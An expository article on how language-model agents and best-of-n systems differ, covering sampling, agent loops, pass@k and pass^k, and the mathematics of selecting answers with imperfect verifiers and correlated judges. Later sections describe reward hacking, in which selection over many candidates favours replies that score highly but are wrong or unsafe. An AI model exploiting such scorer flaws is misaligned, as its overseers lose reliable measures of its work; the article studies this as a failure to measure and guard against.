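# Language-model agents that generate and select among candidate responses, compared with plain prompted models

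## What separates a prompted model, a best-of-n system and an agent

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Most people know it as a chatbot, where they write a prompt and read the reply. Engineers also build best-of-n systems and agents from the same model. A best-of-n system samples several replies to one prompt and keeps the one that looks best. A language-model agent runs the model in a loop with tools, such as a command line or web search, so that it can act, read the result and act again. Some agents also sample several actions, or several complete attempts at a task, and keep one.

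Prompted models, best-of-n systems and agents are easy to confuse. If a bug-fixing agent does well, the cause might be its tools, its selection among candidate responses, or simply a good model, and nobody can tell which without testing these parts separately.

### One prompt, many possible replies

A language model holds no fixed answer to a question. For any stretch of text it computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until a token comes up that marks the end. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole reply:

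P(reply | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(t_K | prompt, t₁, …, t_K₋₁)

For each prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over whole replies, and the reply the user sees is one sample from it. Sending the same prompt again draws another sample. A different token early in the reply can change everything after it, so one reply to a maths question may be right and the next wrong.

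A setting called temperature (T) controls how varied the draws are. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1, they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches one. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding.

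A low temperature suits a single attempt, but a higher one helps when a model has many attempts, because it makes the answers more varied. A hundred near-copies of one wrong answer are no more useful than one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues measured this effect on a small code-writing model from OpenAI in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The best temperature was 0.2 when the model had one attempt at a problem, and 0.8 when it had 100 attempts and only one had to be correct.

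A plain prompted model is a language model that receives a prompt and returns one sampled reply, without using tools or selecting among candidates. A reply that begins with pages of reasoning still counts as one sample.

### Drawing several and keeping one

Basic best-of-n fits in three lines:

1. Send the same prompt to the model n times and collect n candidates, each drawn independently.
2. Score or compare the candidates with a selector.
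3. Return the candidate that the selector prefers and throw the others away.

A best-of-n system leaves the generator, the model that proposes the candidates, unchanged. It uses more compute than a prompted model because it generates n replies instead of one and then runs a selector. The extra replies make it more likely that at least one is correct. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that this leads to a correct final answer only if the candidates differ enough and the selector is reliable.

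The oldest selectors in this line of work are trained models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one to choose among solutions to grade-school maths problems written by OpenAI's GPT-3. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to output the probability that a solution is right. They then sampled 100 solutions to each new problem and returned the one with the highest score. This improved results about as much as they would have expected from using a model 30 times larger. A selector that judges whether each candidate is correct, or how good it is, is called a verifier. This one is also an early example of what is now called a reward model, which is a model trained to score replies.

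A majority vote needs no training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and returned the most common final answer. The idea is that correct reasoning can reach the same answer by many routes, while mistakes tend to produce different answers. With Google's PaLM model, accuracy on the same kind of grade-school problem rose from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. The paper states that voting works only when the answers come from a fixed set, so that two of them can match. Numbers and multiple-choice letters meet this condition, but essays don't, and two working programs rarely match.

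When the candidates are programs, a test suite can run each one and reject those that give wrong output. Where there is neither a matching answer nor a test, engineers use a language-model judge, an ordinary model instructed to score the candidates one at a time, in pairs or as a whole list. *FUSE* (2026), a paper on combining several verifiers, describes language models and reward models as the typical choice of verifier in best-of-n.

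Chen and colleagues measured how much the selector matters by holding the generator fixed and changing only the selection method. On 164 short Python problems, generating one sample per problem solved 37.7%. With 100 samples per problem, choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the generator solved 44.5%, while choosing one that passed the unit tests solved 77.5%.

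That last figure is inflated because the same tests selected and graded the programs. It is best read as the share of problems for which at least one of the 100 candidates was correct. On that reading, for a third of all problems, the generator wrote a working program but the low-compute selector chose a broken one.

### The agent loop

None of the systems so far can look anything up or change anything. For that the model needs a program around it, which engineers call a scaffold or a harness. The scaffold runs the loop, executes the tool calls and manages the context, meaning the text that the model receives. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes in detail how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. (OpenAI gave the same name to the 2021 model that Chen and colleagues tested.)

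The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, general instructions, a list of the available tools with their parameters, the current folder, and a description of which files the agent may write to. The model then generates a reply by sampling tokens as usual. If the reply is a message to the user, the work is over. The reply may instead contain a tool call, which is structured text naming a tool and its arguments (say, the shell command that prints a file). In that case, the scaffold executes the call on the machine, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model.

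One pass of this kind is a turn, and all the turns in one attempt at a task make up a run. Usage varies; Bolin, for example, uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls.

Only the scaffold acts on the machine. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". The scaffold can refuse the request, run it in an isolated environment, or ask a person first.

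The design goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, who prompted a model to alternate between written thoughts, actions and observations. Their notation makes the structure plain. At time t the context is everything so far,

c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_t₋₁, a_t₋₁, o_t),

where each o is an observation and each a an action, and the next action is a draw from π(a_t | c_t). A thought counts as an action that changes nothing outside the context. So each turn is a plain prompted model all over again, with a longer prompt. What is new is that part of the prompt now comes from the world: an error message, a web page, the contents of a file that the user never mentioned.

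The prompt keeps growing, and a long run can fill the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens for input and output together. Once the history passes a certain length, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter stand-in. The growth also costs money because the scaffold resends the full history at every turn. Bolin explains that Codex keeps each old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one so that the servers can reuse earlier computation.

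A run normally ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Joshi also lists other causes: a person pressing Stop, a limit on the number of passes (about 100 in Joshi's own scaffold), a spending cap and an unrecoverable failure. Yao and colleagues gave their model a "finish" action and limited it to seven steps on one benchmark and five on another.

A run can end normally and still fail, though. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent may say in its last message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

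### Selection is an optional extra

Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes four conditions that a scaffold must meet to count as a harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of the context; and some control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Macedo argues that without the loop, the system is a generator that answers once and stops. The conditions don't include choosing among candidates, which seems right because many working agents don't do it.

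METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes both ReAct and Codex as simple loops that take an action, see the result and repeat. METR's own Triframe scaffold also has a selector, which rates several possible actions before one is carried out. Codex can produce several candidates too. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, a user who sends a task to the cloud version can request up to four attempts. When OpenAI introduced the feature, it left the selection to users. Its announcement, quoted in the company forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, invited them to look through the solutions and "pick the best approach".

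An agent in a simple loop checks its work but doesn't select among candidates. For example, it runs the tests, sees that two failed, and edits the file again. It is using feedback to revise a single attempt, whereas selection requires comparing at least two candidates and discarding at least one.

An agent has more places to put a selector. The selector can choose among final answers, as in the maths experiments, among complete runs, or among actions at every turn, where the model proposes several and the scaffold executes one. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) treats best-of-n over whole runs and step-wise best-of-n as separate methods. Step-wise selection requires more foresight because the selector has to choose an action before seeing what follows from it, which a selector over complete runs can see. In the version that *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM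 Agents* (2026) studies, an off-the-shelf model picks the action without any simulation of its consequences.

With a loop or without, with a selector or without, there are four combinations.

| System | Example | What the generator observes | What the system can change | Where it can catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop, no selection | A plain prompted model | The prompt | Nothing | Only within the reply itself |
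| No loop, selection | Self-consistency; a verifier ranking 100 solutions | The prompt | Nothing, apart from test copies that the selector uses | When the selector compares finished candidates |
| Loop, no selection | ReAct; Codex with one attempt | The prompt and the result of every action | Whatever its tools and permissions reach | At any later turn, if an observation reveals it |
| Loop and selection | Triframe; Codex with several attempts | The prompt and the results of actions in its own run | The same, though parallel runs need separate copies | At later turns, and again when the selector chooses an action or a run |

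The ReAct paper already contained most of this comparison. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia articles, PaLM answered 28.7% correctly as a plain prompted model. A vote over 21 sampled answers, with no tools, scored 33.4%. The ReAct loop, with a simple Wikipedia search and no vote, scored 27.4%, slightly below the plain model and six points below the vote.

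On Fever, where the task is to check claims against Wikipedia, the plain model got 57.1%, the vote 60.4% and the loop 60.9%. Combining the vote and the loop gave the best scores. On HotpotQA, the system got 35.1% when it fell back on the vote after a run failed to finish. On Fever, it got 64.6% when it started with the vote and switched to the loop if no answer had a clear majority. The loop and the vote clearly helped with different things, though a 2022 model with a crude search tool is a poor guide to how much tools help today.

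### One broken program, four ways

Suppose a shop has a script that adds up invoices. In one test, the script adds "1,200" and "250" and returns 251 instead of 1450. The owner pastes the function `total()` and the test result into a prompt, but the fault is in a helper function, `parse_amount()`, which cuts off everything after a comma. Someone wrote it that way because a few foreign invoices use "3,50" for three and a half, and the shop counts whole units.

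A plain prompted model receives only what the owner pasted. It may well infer that the comma is the cause, since 251 is 1 plus 250, but it has no information about what the helper looks like or why it looks that way. It writes a new `total()` that strips out commas before calling the helper, and the owner has to run it to find out whether it works.

Suppose the model now generates five patches, and a small program applies each one to a fresh copy of the script and runs the shop's test suite. Three patches fail and two pass, and the owner gets one of the two. This is better than using an untested patch, but the test output goes only to the selector. If all five patches had failed, the model would not have used those failures to write a sixth. Feeding the failures back to the model would make the system a loop. A vote would be useless here because five patches are seldom identical, and a judge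 would have the same incomplete prompt as the generator.

A worse problem is that the winning patch strips commas from every amount, so an invoice for "3,50" now counts as 350. No test covers that case in `total()`, so the selector passed a wrong patch, which is called a false acceptance. The damage false acceptances do as n grows can be calculated mathematically. In an early experiment, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy fell once their verifier had more than about 400 solutions to choose from.

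An agent can run commands and use the results to decide what to do next. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* recommends starting a bug fix by reproducing the fault, then proposing a patch and running the checks. On the shop's script, an agent might run the test in the first turn and get 251. In the second turn it opens the file with `parse_amount()`, in the third it edits the helper to drop commas, and in the fourth it runs the whole suite. The original test passes, but another test, which expects "3,50" to give 3, now fails. With that failure in its context, the agent rewrites the rule so that a comma followed by exactly three digits separates thousands and any other comma ends the number. All tests then pass, and the agent stops with a short message.

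This run went well partly because the agent happened to edit the helper, which had a test for the odd case. Another run of the same agent could have patched `total()` instead, seen every test pass, and stopped with the same fault that the best-of-five system let through. The agent also worked on real files, so a careless command in the third turn could have deleted the invoices, and the agent would have noticed only in a later turn.

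With selection added, three runs might each start from a separate copy of the repository. OpenAI's manual describes the cloud version of Codex as working this way, with each task in an isolated environment with its own clone of the code. One run patches `total()`, one repairs the helper properly, and one hits its turn limit with tests still failing. The test suite eliminates the third run, but the first two both pass. A judge or a person who reads both patches might notice that only one handles "3,50".

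Copies are easy to make for code. They are harder to make when the task is to send an email or pay a supplier, because nobody can run such a task three times and discard two of the results. Selecting before each action suits those tasks better, since only the chosen action is carried out. It could also have stopped the command that deletes the invoices, but it would have been less likely to catch the bad patch to `total()`, which looks sensible when it is written.

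### Counting successes: pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Each run is a random sample, so a single success or failure is weak evidence of how well a system performs. Researchers therefore repeat the same task and report one of three numbers.

- **pass@1** is the average share of tasks that the system solves in a single run.
- **pass@k**, also called coverage, is the share of tasks that at least one of k runs solves.
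- **pass^k** (read "pass hat k") is the share of tasks that all k runs solve.

If an agent solves a task with probability 0.8 on each independent run, its pass@1 is 0.8. The probability that at least one of five runs succeeds, pass@5, is 1 − 0.2⁵, which is above 0.999. The probability that all five succeed, pass^5, is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where an agent that handles a refund correctly only four times out of five is a liability. In the benchmark, a language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight runs, was about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so some tasks must have been close to certain for the agent and others close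 to hopeless. In the extreme case, where an agent always solves 80 tasks out of 100 and never the other 20, pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 are all exactly 0.8. Repeated runs are needed to distinguish this case from one where the agent has an 80% chance on every task, because the average success rate is the same in both.

To estimate the numbers, researchers usually record more runs than k. If c of m recorded runs of a task succeeded, the estimates for that task are

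pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)  and  pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Averaging over tasks gives the score for the benchmark. The formulas count how many groups of k recorded runs contain at least one success, or nothing but successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 0.22. Raising the observed rate of 0.8 to the fifth power would give 0.33 again, but that shortcut comes out too high on average, because a lucky extra success raises the fifth power by more than an unlucky failure lowers it. Chen and colleagues, who use the first formula, point out that the matching shortcut for pass@k is biased as well.

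Coverage equals the success rate of a best-of-k system only if the selector picks a correct candidate every time there is one. Otherwise the system scores lower, and with a bad enough selector it can score below pass@1 while generating k times as many responses.

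## The mathematics of picking one answer with an imperfect judge

For a best-of-n system to get a task right, the generator has to write at least one correct candidate and the selector has to pick it:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(the selector picks a correct one, given that one exists).

Coverage, the chance that at least one candidate is correct, rises with every extra sample. The chance of picking a correct candidate depends on the selector's mistakes, and it can fall as candidates are added because the selector might choose one of the new wrong ones.

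### Coverage when tasks differ in difficulty

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try. It fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so the coverage of n tries is

C_n = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has a 0.27 chance of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that at least one of ten tries is correct, called coverage, is 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 0.96. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared that figure with data from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older Meta model that had an average success rate of 27% on 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. When Iyengar used each problem's own success rate instead of the average, coverage at ten tries was only 61%.

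The reason is that the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. In an extreme case, a model might solve half of its problems 54% of the time and the other half never. Its average success rate would also be 27%, but its coverage would stay below 50% however often it tried. More generally, the chance that all n tries fail, (1 − p)^n, is a convex function of p, so its average over tasks of varying difficulty is larger than its value at the average p. For a given average success rate, differences in difficulty therefore always lower coverage. The first few tries solve most of the easy tasks, so later tries add coverage mainly by solving hard ones.

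Coverage still gets high with enough samples. With 10,000 samples per problem, the same model's coverage on MATH reached 98%, while the accuracy of a majority vote over the samples stayed near 43%. If the most common answer to a problem is wrong, more samples only make the vote more likely to select it.

Adding a second model helps less than it would if the two models failed independently. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same MATH problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. Mixing the two added 1.6 points in Iyengar's test, compared with the about 5 points expected if their failures were independent. Coding agents also tend to fail on the same problems. All 175 systems submitted to the benchmark SWE-bench Verified failed on the same 26 of its 500 real software issues.

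### A ceiling that more samples cannot raise

A verifier then accepts or rejects each candidate. It accepts a correct candidate with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, the false-acceptance rate. The system returns one of the accepted candidates at random. If the verifier rejects them all, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

Each candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. It is wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). Its total chance of acceptance is

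s = a + f(1 − p).

The verifier accepts at least one of n independent candidates with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. Any accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, and this doesn't depend on how many others got through. Multiplying the two gives the success rate:

S_n = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n).

As n grows, the bracket approaches 1, so success approaches a/s, the verifier's precision (the share of accepted candidates that are correct). Iyengar proves a more general version for mixtures of generators.

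A verifier with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1 is decent by most standards. If p = 0.3, then a = 0.27, s = 0.34 and the ceiling is 0.79.

| Candidates (n) | Coverage | Success after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.79 |

With one candidate, the verifier lowers accuracy because it rejects a tenth of the correct answers and there is no other candidate to return. With ten candidates, the system has nearly reached its ceiling. It returns a correct answer in only 78% of cases, although at least one candidate is correct in 97%.

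Sampling should also stop at the first accepted candidate, because every accepted candidate for a given task has the same probability a/s of being right, and further samples don't improve it. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping there matched the success of a fixed plan while spending 5–25% less.

The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right are

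a / (f(1 − p)) = p/(1 − p) × τ/f,

so the verifier multiplies the generator's own odds by τ/f. In the example this factor is 9. Raising τ from 0.9 to 1 lifts the ceiling only from 0.79 to 0.81, since a rejected correct answer can usually be replaced by sampling again. Cutting f from 0.1 to 0.01 lifts it to 0.97.

The same verifier is far less useful on a hard task. If p = 0.01, multiplying the odds by 9 caps accuracy at about 0.08, so more than nine in ten accepted answers are wrong.

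Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, effectively ran a controlled test of this formula. Hou used a small open model, which was right 20.9% of the time, to generate 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school maths questions. A program with access to the correct answers acted as the verifier, and Hou flipped a chosen share of its verdicts at random.

| Selector, choosing among 32 answers | Accuracy |
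|---|---|
| Exact checker | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% flipped | 21.1% |
| Check of the answer's format only | 21.3% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% |

With the exact checker, accuracy equaled coverage, as expected. Flipping 10% of verdicts gives τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the same verifier as in the worked example. If every question had the average success rate of 20.9%, the formula would predict about 70% accuracy. The measured accuracy was 53%, probably because the questions differ in difficulty, which lowers the average ceiling just as it lowers coverage. Majority voting was more accurate than selection by a verifier that had 30% of its verdicts flipped.

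The format check measured a real property of each answer, but selecting with it was no better than selecting at random. Hou also used the same faulty verifiers to provide the reward for training the model. Flipping 10% of the verdicts did not measurably hurt training, but it removed 43% of the possible gain from selection. Training averages over many verdicts, so random mistakes partly cancel, whereas selection depends on the verdict for the one answer it picks.

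### Resampling until the tests pass

The best-known study of this ceiling is *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). Much of the excitement at the time was about letting a cheap model retry until its program passed the tests. The paper examined whether a weak model could catch up with a strong one this way.

The study used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each comes with a small official test suite, and other researchers had written extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests. The small suite served as the verifier and the extended suite as the truth, so a program that passed the small suite but failed the extended one counted as a false acceptance. Each model generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

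Among programs that passed the small suite, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy, so they could not have matched it even with unlimited tries. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. For instance, one program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also rounded them down to integers, but it passed because the small suite contained only integers.

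The researchers then added a penalty for mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, accepting a wrong one lost between 0 and 8 points, and giving up after K tries earned nothing. There was no penalty for sampling. When the penalty for accepting a wrong program was 4 points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models shown, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of tries was zero.

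A later try is worse than an earlier one, even though the language model doesn't change, because the tasks still unsolved tend to be harder. The paper's appendix shows this with a simple mathematical model that has two kinds of task. With values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy (Llama solves them 87% of the time) and 42% are hard (13% of the time). The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

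Suppose the tests reject the first program. That happens on 9.75% of tries at an easy task and 65.25% of tries at a hard one, so Bayes' rule raises the probability that the task is hard from 0.42 to 0.83. Working through three tries gives:

| Try, if the tests rejected all earlier ones | Probability that the task is hard | Tests pass a correct program | Tests pass a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
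| 1 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

By the third try, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two tries. If it does four times as much harm, only the first try is worth making, and if it does ten times as much, no try is.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. When human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted, they found a larger share of wrong answers among those that had taken the model more attempts. Language-model judges that rechecked the same answers underestimated the problem. An answer that passes on the hundredth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first, but a user who sees only the final answer doesn't know how many attempts it took.

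Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, which are often ambiguous about edge cases, so some programs marked wrong may be fair readings of the task. The false-acceptance rate rose steeply with more tries for Llama 3.1 70B but only slowly for Code Llama, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The models they tested are also old. The ceiling still follows from the algebra and applies to any model whose verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers.

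Iyengar repeated part of the analysis in 2026 and got what looks like the opposite result. On HumanEval+, 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the small test suite, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the stronger the model, the larger the share of its wrong programs that passed.

Both results hold because they concern different rates. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, which is f. The 2024 comparison between weak and strong models measures the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is 1 − a/s. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time, a weak one is right 10% of the time, and every correct program passes the tests. Out of 100 programs, the strong model writes 90 correct ones and 10 wrong ones, of which about 3 pass. The weak model writes 10 correct ones and 90 wrong ones, of which 1 or 2 pass. Because the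 strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, only about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 12% of the weak model's. The strong model's wrong programs may pass more often because its mistakes are subtler and harder for a few tests to catch.

Iyengar found that, with a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from a stronger generator than from a weaker one. The effect disappeared when Iyengar reset the passing score for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A test suite has no passing score to adjust in this way, so anyone who switches to a better generator and keeps the old tests should measure f again.

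### More judges with the same blind spots

One way to lower f is to take a majority vote among several judges, which works very well if they err independently. Three such judges, each with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, have a combined τ of 0.972 and f of 0.028, which raises the ceiling in the earlier example from 0.79 to 0.94.

Unfortunately, a wrong answer that fools one judge tends to fool the others. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on questions about what one sentence implies about another. The right answer to each question was the majority view of 100 people. To measure how much independent information k judges provide, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

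n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, n_eff is 2.18, so the panel was worth about two independent judges. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6. A hundred judges of this kind would not be worth three independent ones.

On one dataset, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the panel fell 14 and 8 points short of what independent judges would have achieved, and the best single judge beat it. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated methods of weighting the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

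The choice of task may explain some of this, because people often disagree about such questions and nine models might share a defensible reading that the crowd rejected. But Kohli again found about two effective votes when the judges chose the better of two replies, which is closer to what a selector does.

Redundant judges waste money, and they can also make selection worse. Write T_k for the probability that a majority of k judges accepts a correct candidate, and F_k for the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The ceiling depends on the ratio of F to T, so Iyengar shows that k judges lower it compared with one exactly when

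F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1.

Voting lowers the ceiling when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers are persuasive and each fools three in four judges, while the other 40% each fool one in twenty. A single random judge accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a very large panel accepts 60%, because it accepts all the persuasive ones and none of the others. If all judges accept the same 90% of correct answers, voting leaves that rate unchanged. With p = 0.4, the ceiling then falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

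Real judges can meet this condition, although the damage Iyengar measured was small. On 500 MATH problems, replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct answers by 2.6%, in relative terms. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges in the pool. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but overall success changed by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls added 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

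No fixed number of judges is best for every task. Iyengar therefore proposes SPLIT, a planner that estimates the error rates and their correlations from a small set of tasks with known answers, then divides the budget between generating candidates and judging them. Across seven benchmarks, SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best plan chosen in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points on at least one benchmark.

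### Choosing the highest score

Many systems skip the accept/reject step and return the candidate with the highest score. With many candidates, accuracy then depends on how often the very highest-scoring ones are correct. This rate can be higher or lower than a judge's average precision. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak verifiers. On the 500 MATH problems, choosing the top-scoring candidate gave 86–93% accuracy, against about 81% for judges that accept or reject. On GPQA it gave about 43%, less than a single judge call.

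Two formulas describe how strongly picking the best of n replies favours high scores. Let u be the share of the generator's possible replies that score no higher than a given one. For a random reply, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n replies falls below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its probability density is n·u^(n−1).

The chance that the best of n outscores one fresh reply is the average of u under this density:

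win rate = n / (n + 1).

The other formula gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the system from the generator's usual behaviour. It averages, over the replies the system returns, the logarithm of how many times likelier selection made each one. Since this factor is n·u^(n−1), the average is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, the win rate is 16/17, or 94%, and the KL divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A typical returned reply is about six times as likely as it was under the generator, and no reply can be more than 16 times as likely. For n = 256, the win rate is 99.6% and the divergence is 4.55 nats. A small divergence suggests that the system keeps most of the generator's abilities.

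Both derivations assume that no two candidates tie and that no reply is common enough to turn up twice. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that the KL formula, which papers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a scorer that prefers 1. Selection can at most return 1 every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets.

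They also showed that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no reply has a probability above δ. For n = 16 this bound is 480δ, so the formula is accurate to 0.05 nats as long as no reply has a probability above about 1 in 10,000. Long essays and programs usually meet this condition, but short numerical answers don't. The win rate n/(n + 1) is also an upper bound.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

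The win rate measures only how often the scorer prefers the selected reply. Whether that reply is actually better depends on the kinds of mistakes the scorer makes.

Suppose a score is the sum of a reply's true quality and a random error, both normally distributed with the same spread. The top score is then high partly because the reply is good and partly because the scorer overrated it. With 16 candidates, the winner's true quality and error are each, on average, 1.25 standard deviations above their means. With 100 candidates, each is about 1.8 above. Economists call this overrating the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize.

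In that example the overrating grows with n, but so does true quality. Quality can suffer when the scorer has a serious flaw that leads it to rate some bad replies highly. Suppose one reply in 100 is worthless but gets a top score, perhaps for a confident tone and tidy formatting. The chance that at least one such reply is among the candidates is 15% at n = 16, 63% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500. Increasing n therefore improves the selected answer at first, but eventually makes a worthless one likely to be selected. Researchers call this reward hacking, although with best-of-n it can happen without any attempt to cheat. It would explain why Cobbe and colleagues' verifier did worse when it had too many solutions to choose from.

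Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, observed this in simulated robots. Their generator turned camera images and an instruction into possible movements, and a physics simulator scored each one for progress and safety. They deliberately added errors to the simulator's predictions. In one test, they replayed saved decisions and allowed the selector to choose only movements that looked safe, so the scores could not have revealed which of these were in fact unsafe. The selector chose an unsafe movement 95 times when choosing from the first 5 candidates and 161 times when choosing from all 75.

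The overall effect was milder. Across 60 task settings, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 with a faulty simulator still raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with a perfect one. Using many candidates did serious harm only in some tasks.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem about best-of-n and similar methods in which stronger optimisation steadily shifts probability towards high scores. As optimisation gets stronger, average true quality must follow one of four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall (reward hacking), or a fall followed by a rise.

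The reason is fairly intuitive from the density n·u^(n−1). A small increase in n shifts probability from replies ranked below u = e^(−1/n) to those ranked above it. This dividing line is at the 94th percentile when n = 16, and it moves up as n grows. More candidates help as long as the replies above the line are truly better, on a suitable average, than those below. If true quality rises with the score up to some rank and then falls, adding candidates can switch from helping to hurting at most once.

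The theorem is stated for any bounded true quality, which is too broad. It needs true quality itself to turn at most once along the ranking. Suppose instead that replies are good between the 40th and 90th percentiles, and again between the 99.9th and 99.99th, and worthless elsewhere. The average quality of the best of n is then

0.9^n − 0.4^n + 0.9999^n − 0.999^n.

It peaks at 0.67 when n = 3, drops to 0.05 around n = 45, climbs back to 0.70 near n = 2,500 and then falls to zero. Real scorers are probably not this strange, but observing one peak doesn't rule out a higher one at larger n.

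The rise and fall can be large in practice. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to choose among answers from a small Llama model. On grade-school maths, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury (2026) point out in *Privacy Without Regret* that best-of-n can approach a 100% win rate while falling further and further short of the true quality it could have achieved. In the worst case, this shortfall grows roughly in proportion to the scorer's typical error times the square root of n.

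### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to use fewer candidates, but this requires knowing the number at which true quality peaks. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding it, HedgeTune, needs a sample of replies with both the scorer's ratings and a trustworthy measure of true quality, which might come from a stronger and more expensive judge. Without such a measure, the peak can't be found from the scores alone, because they keep rising past it.

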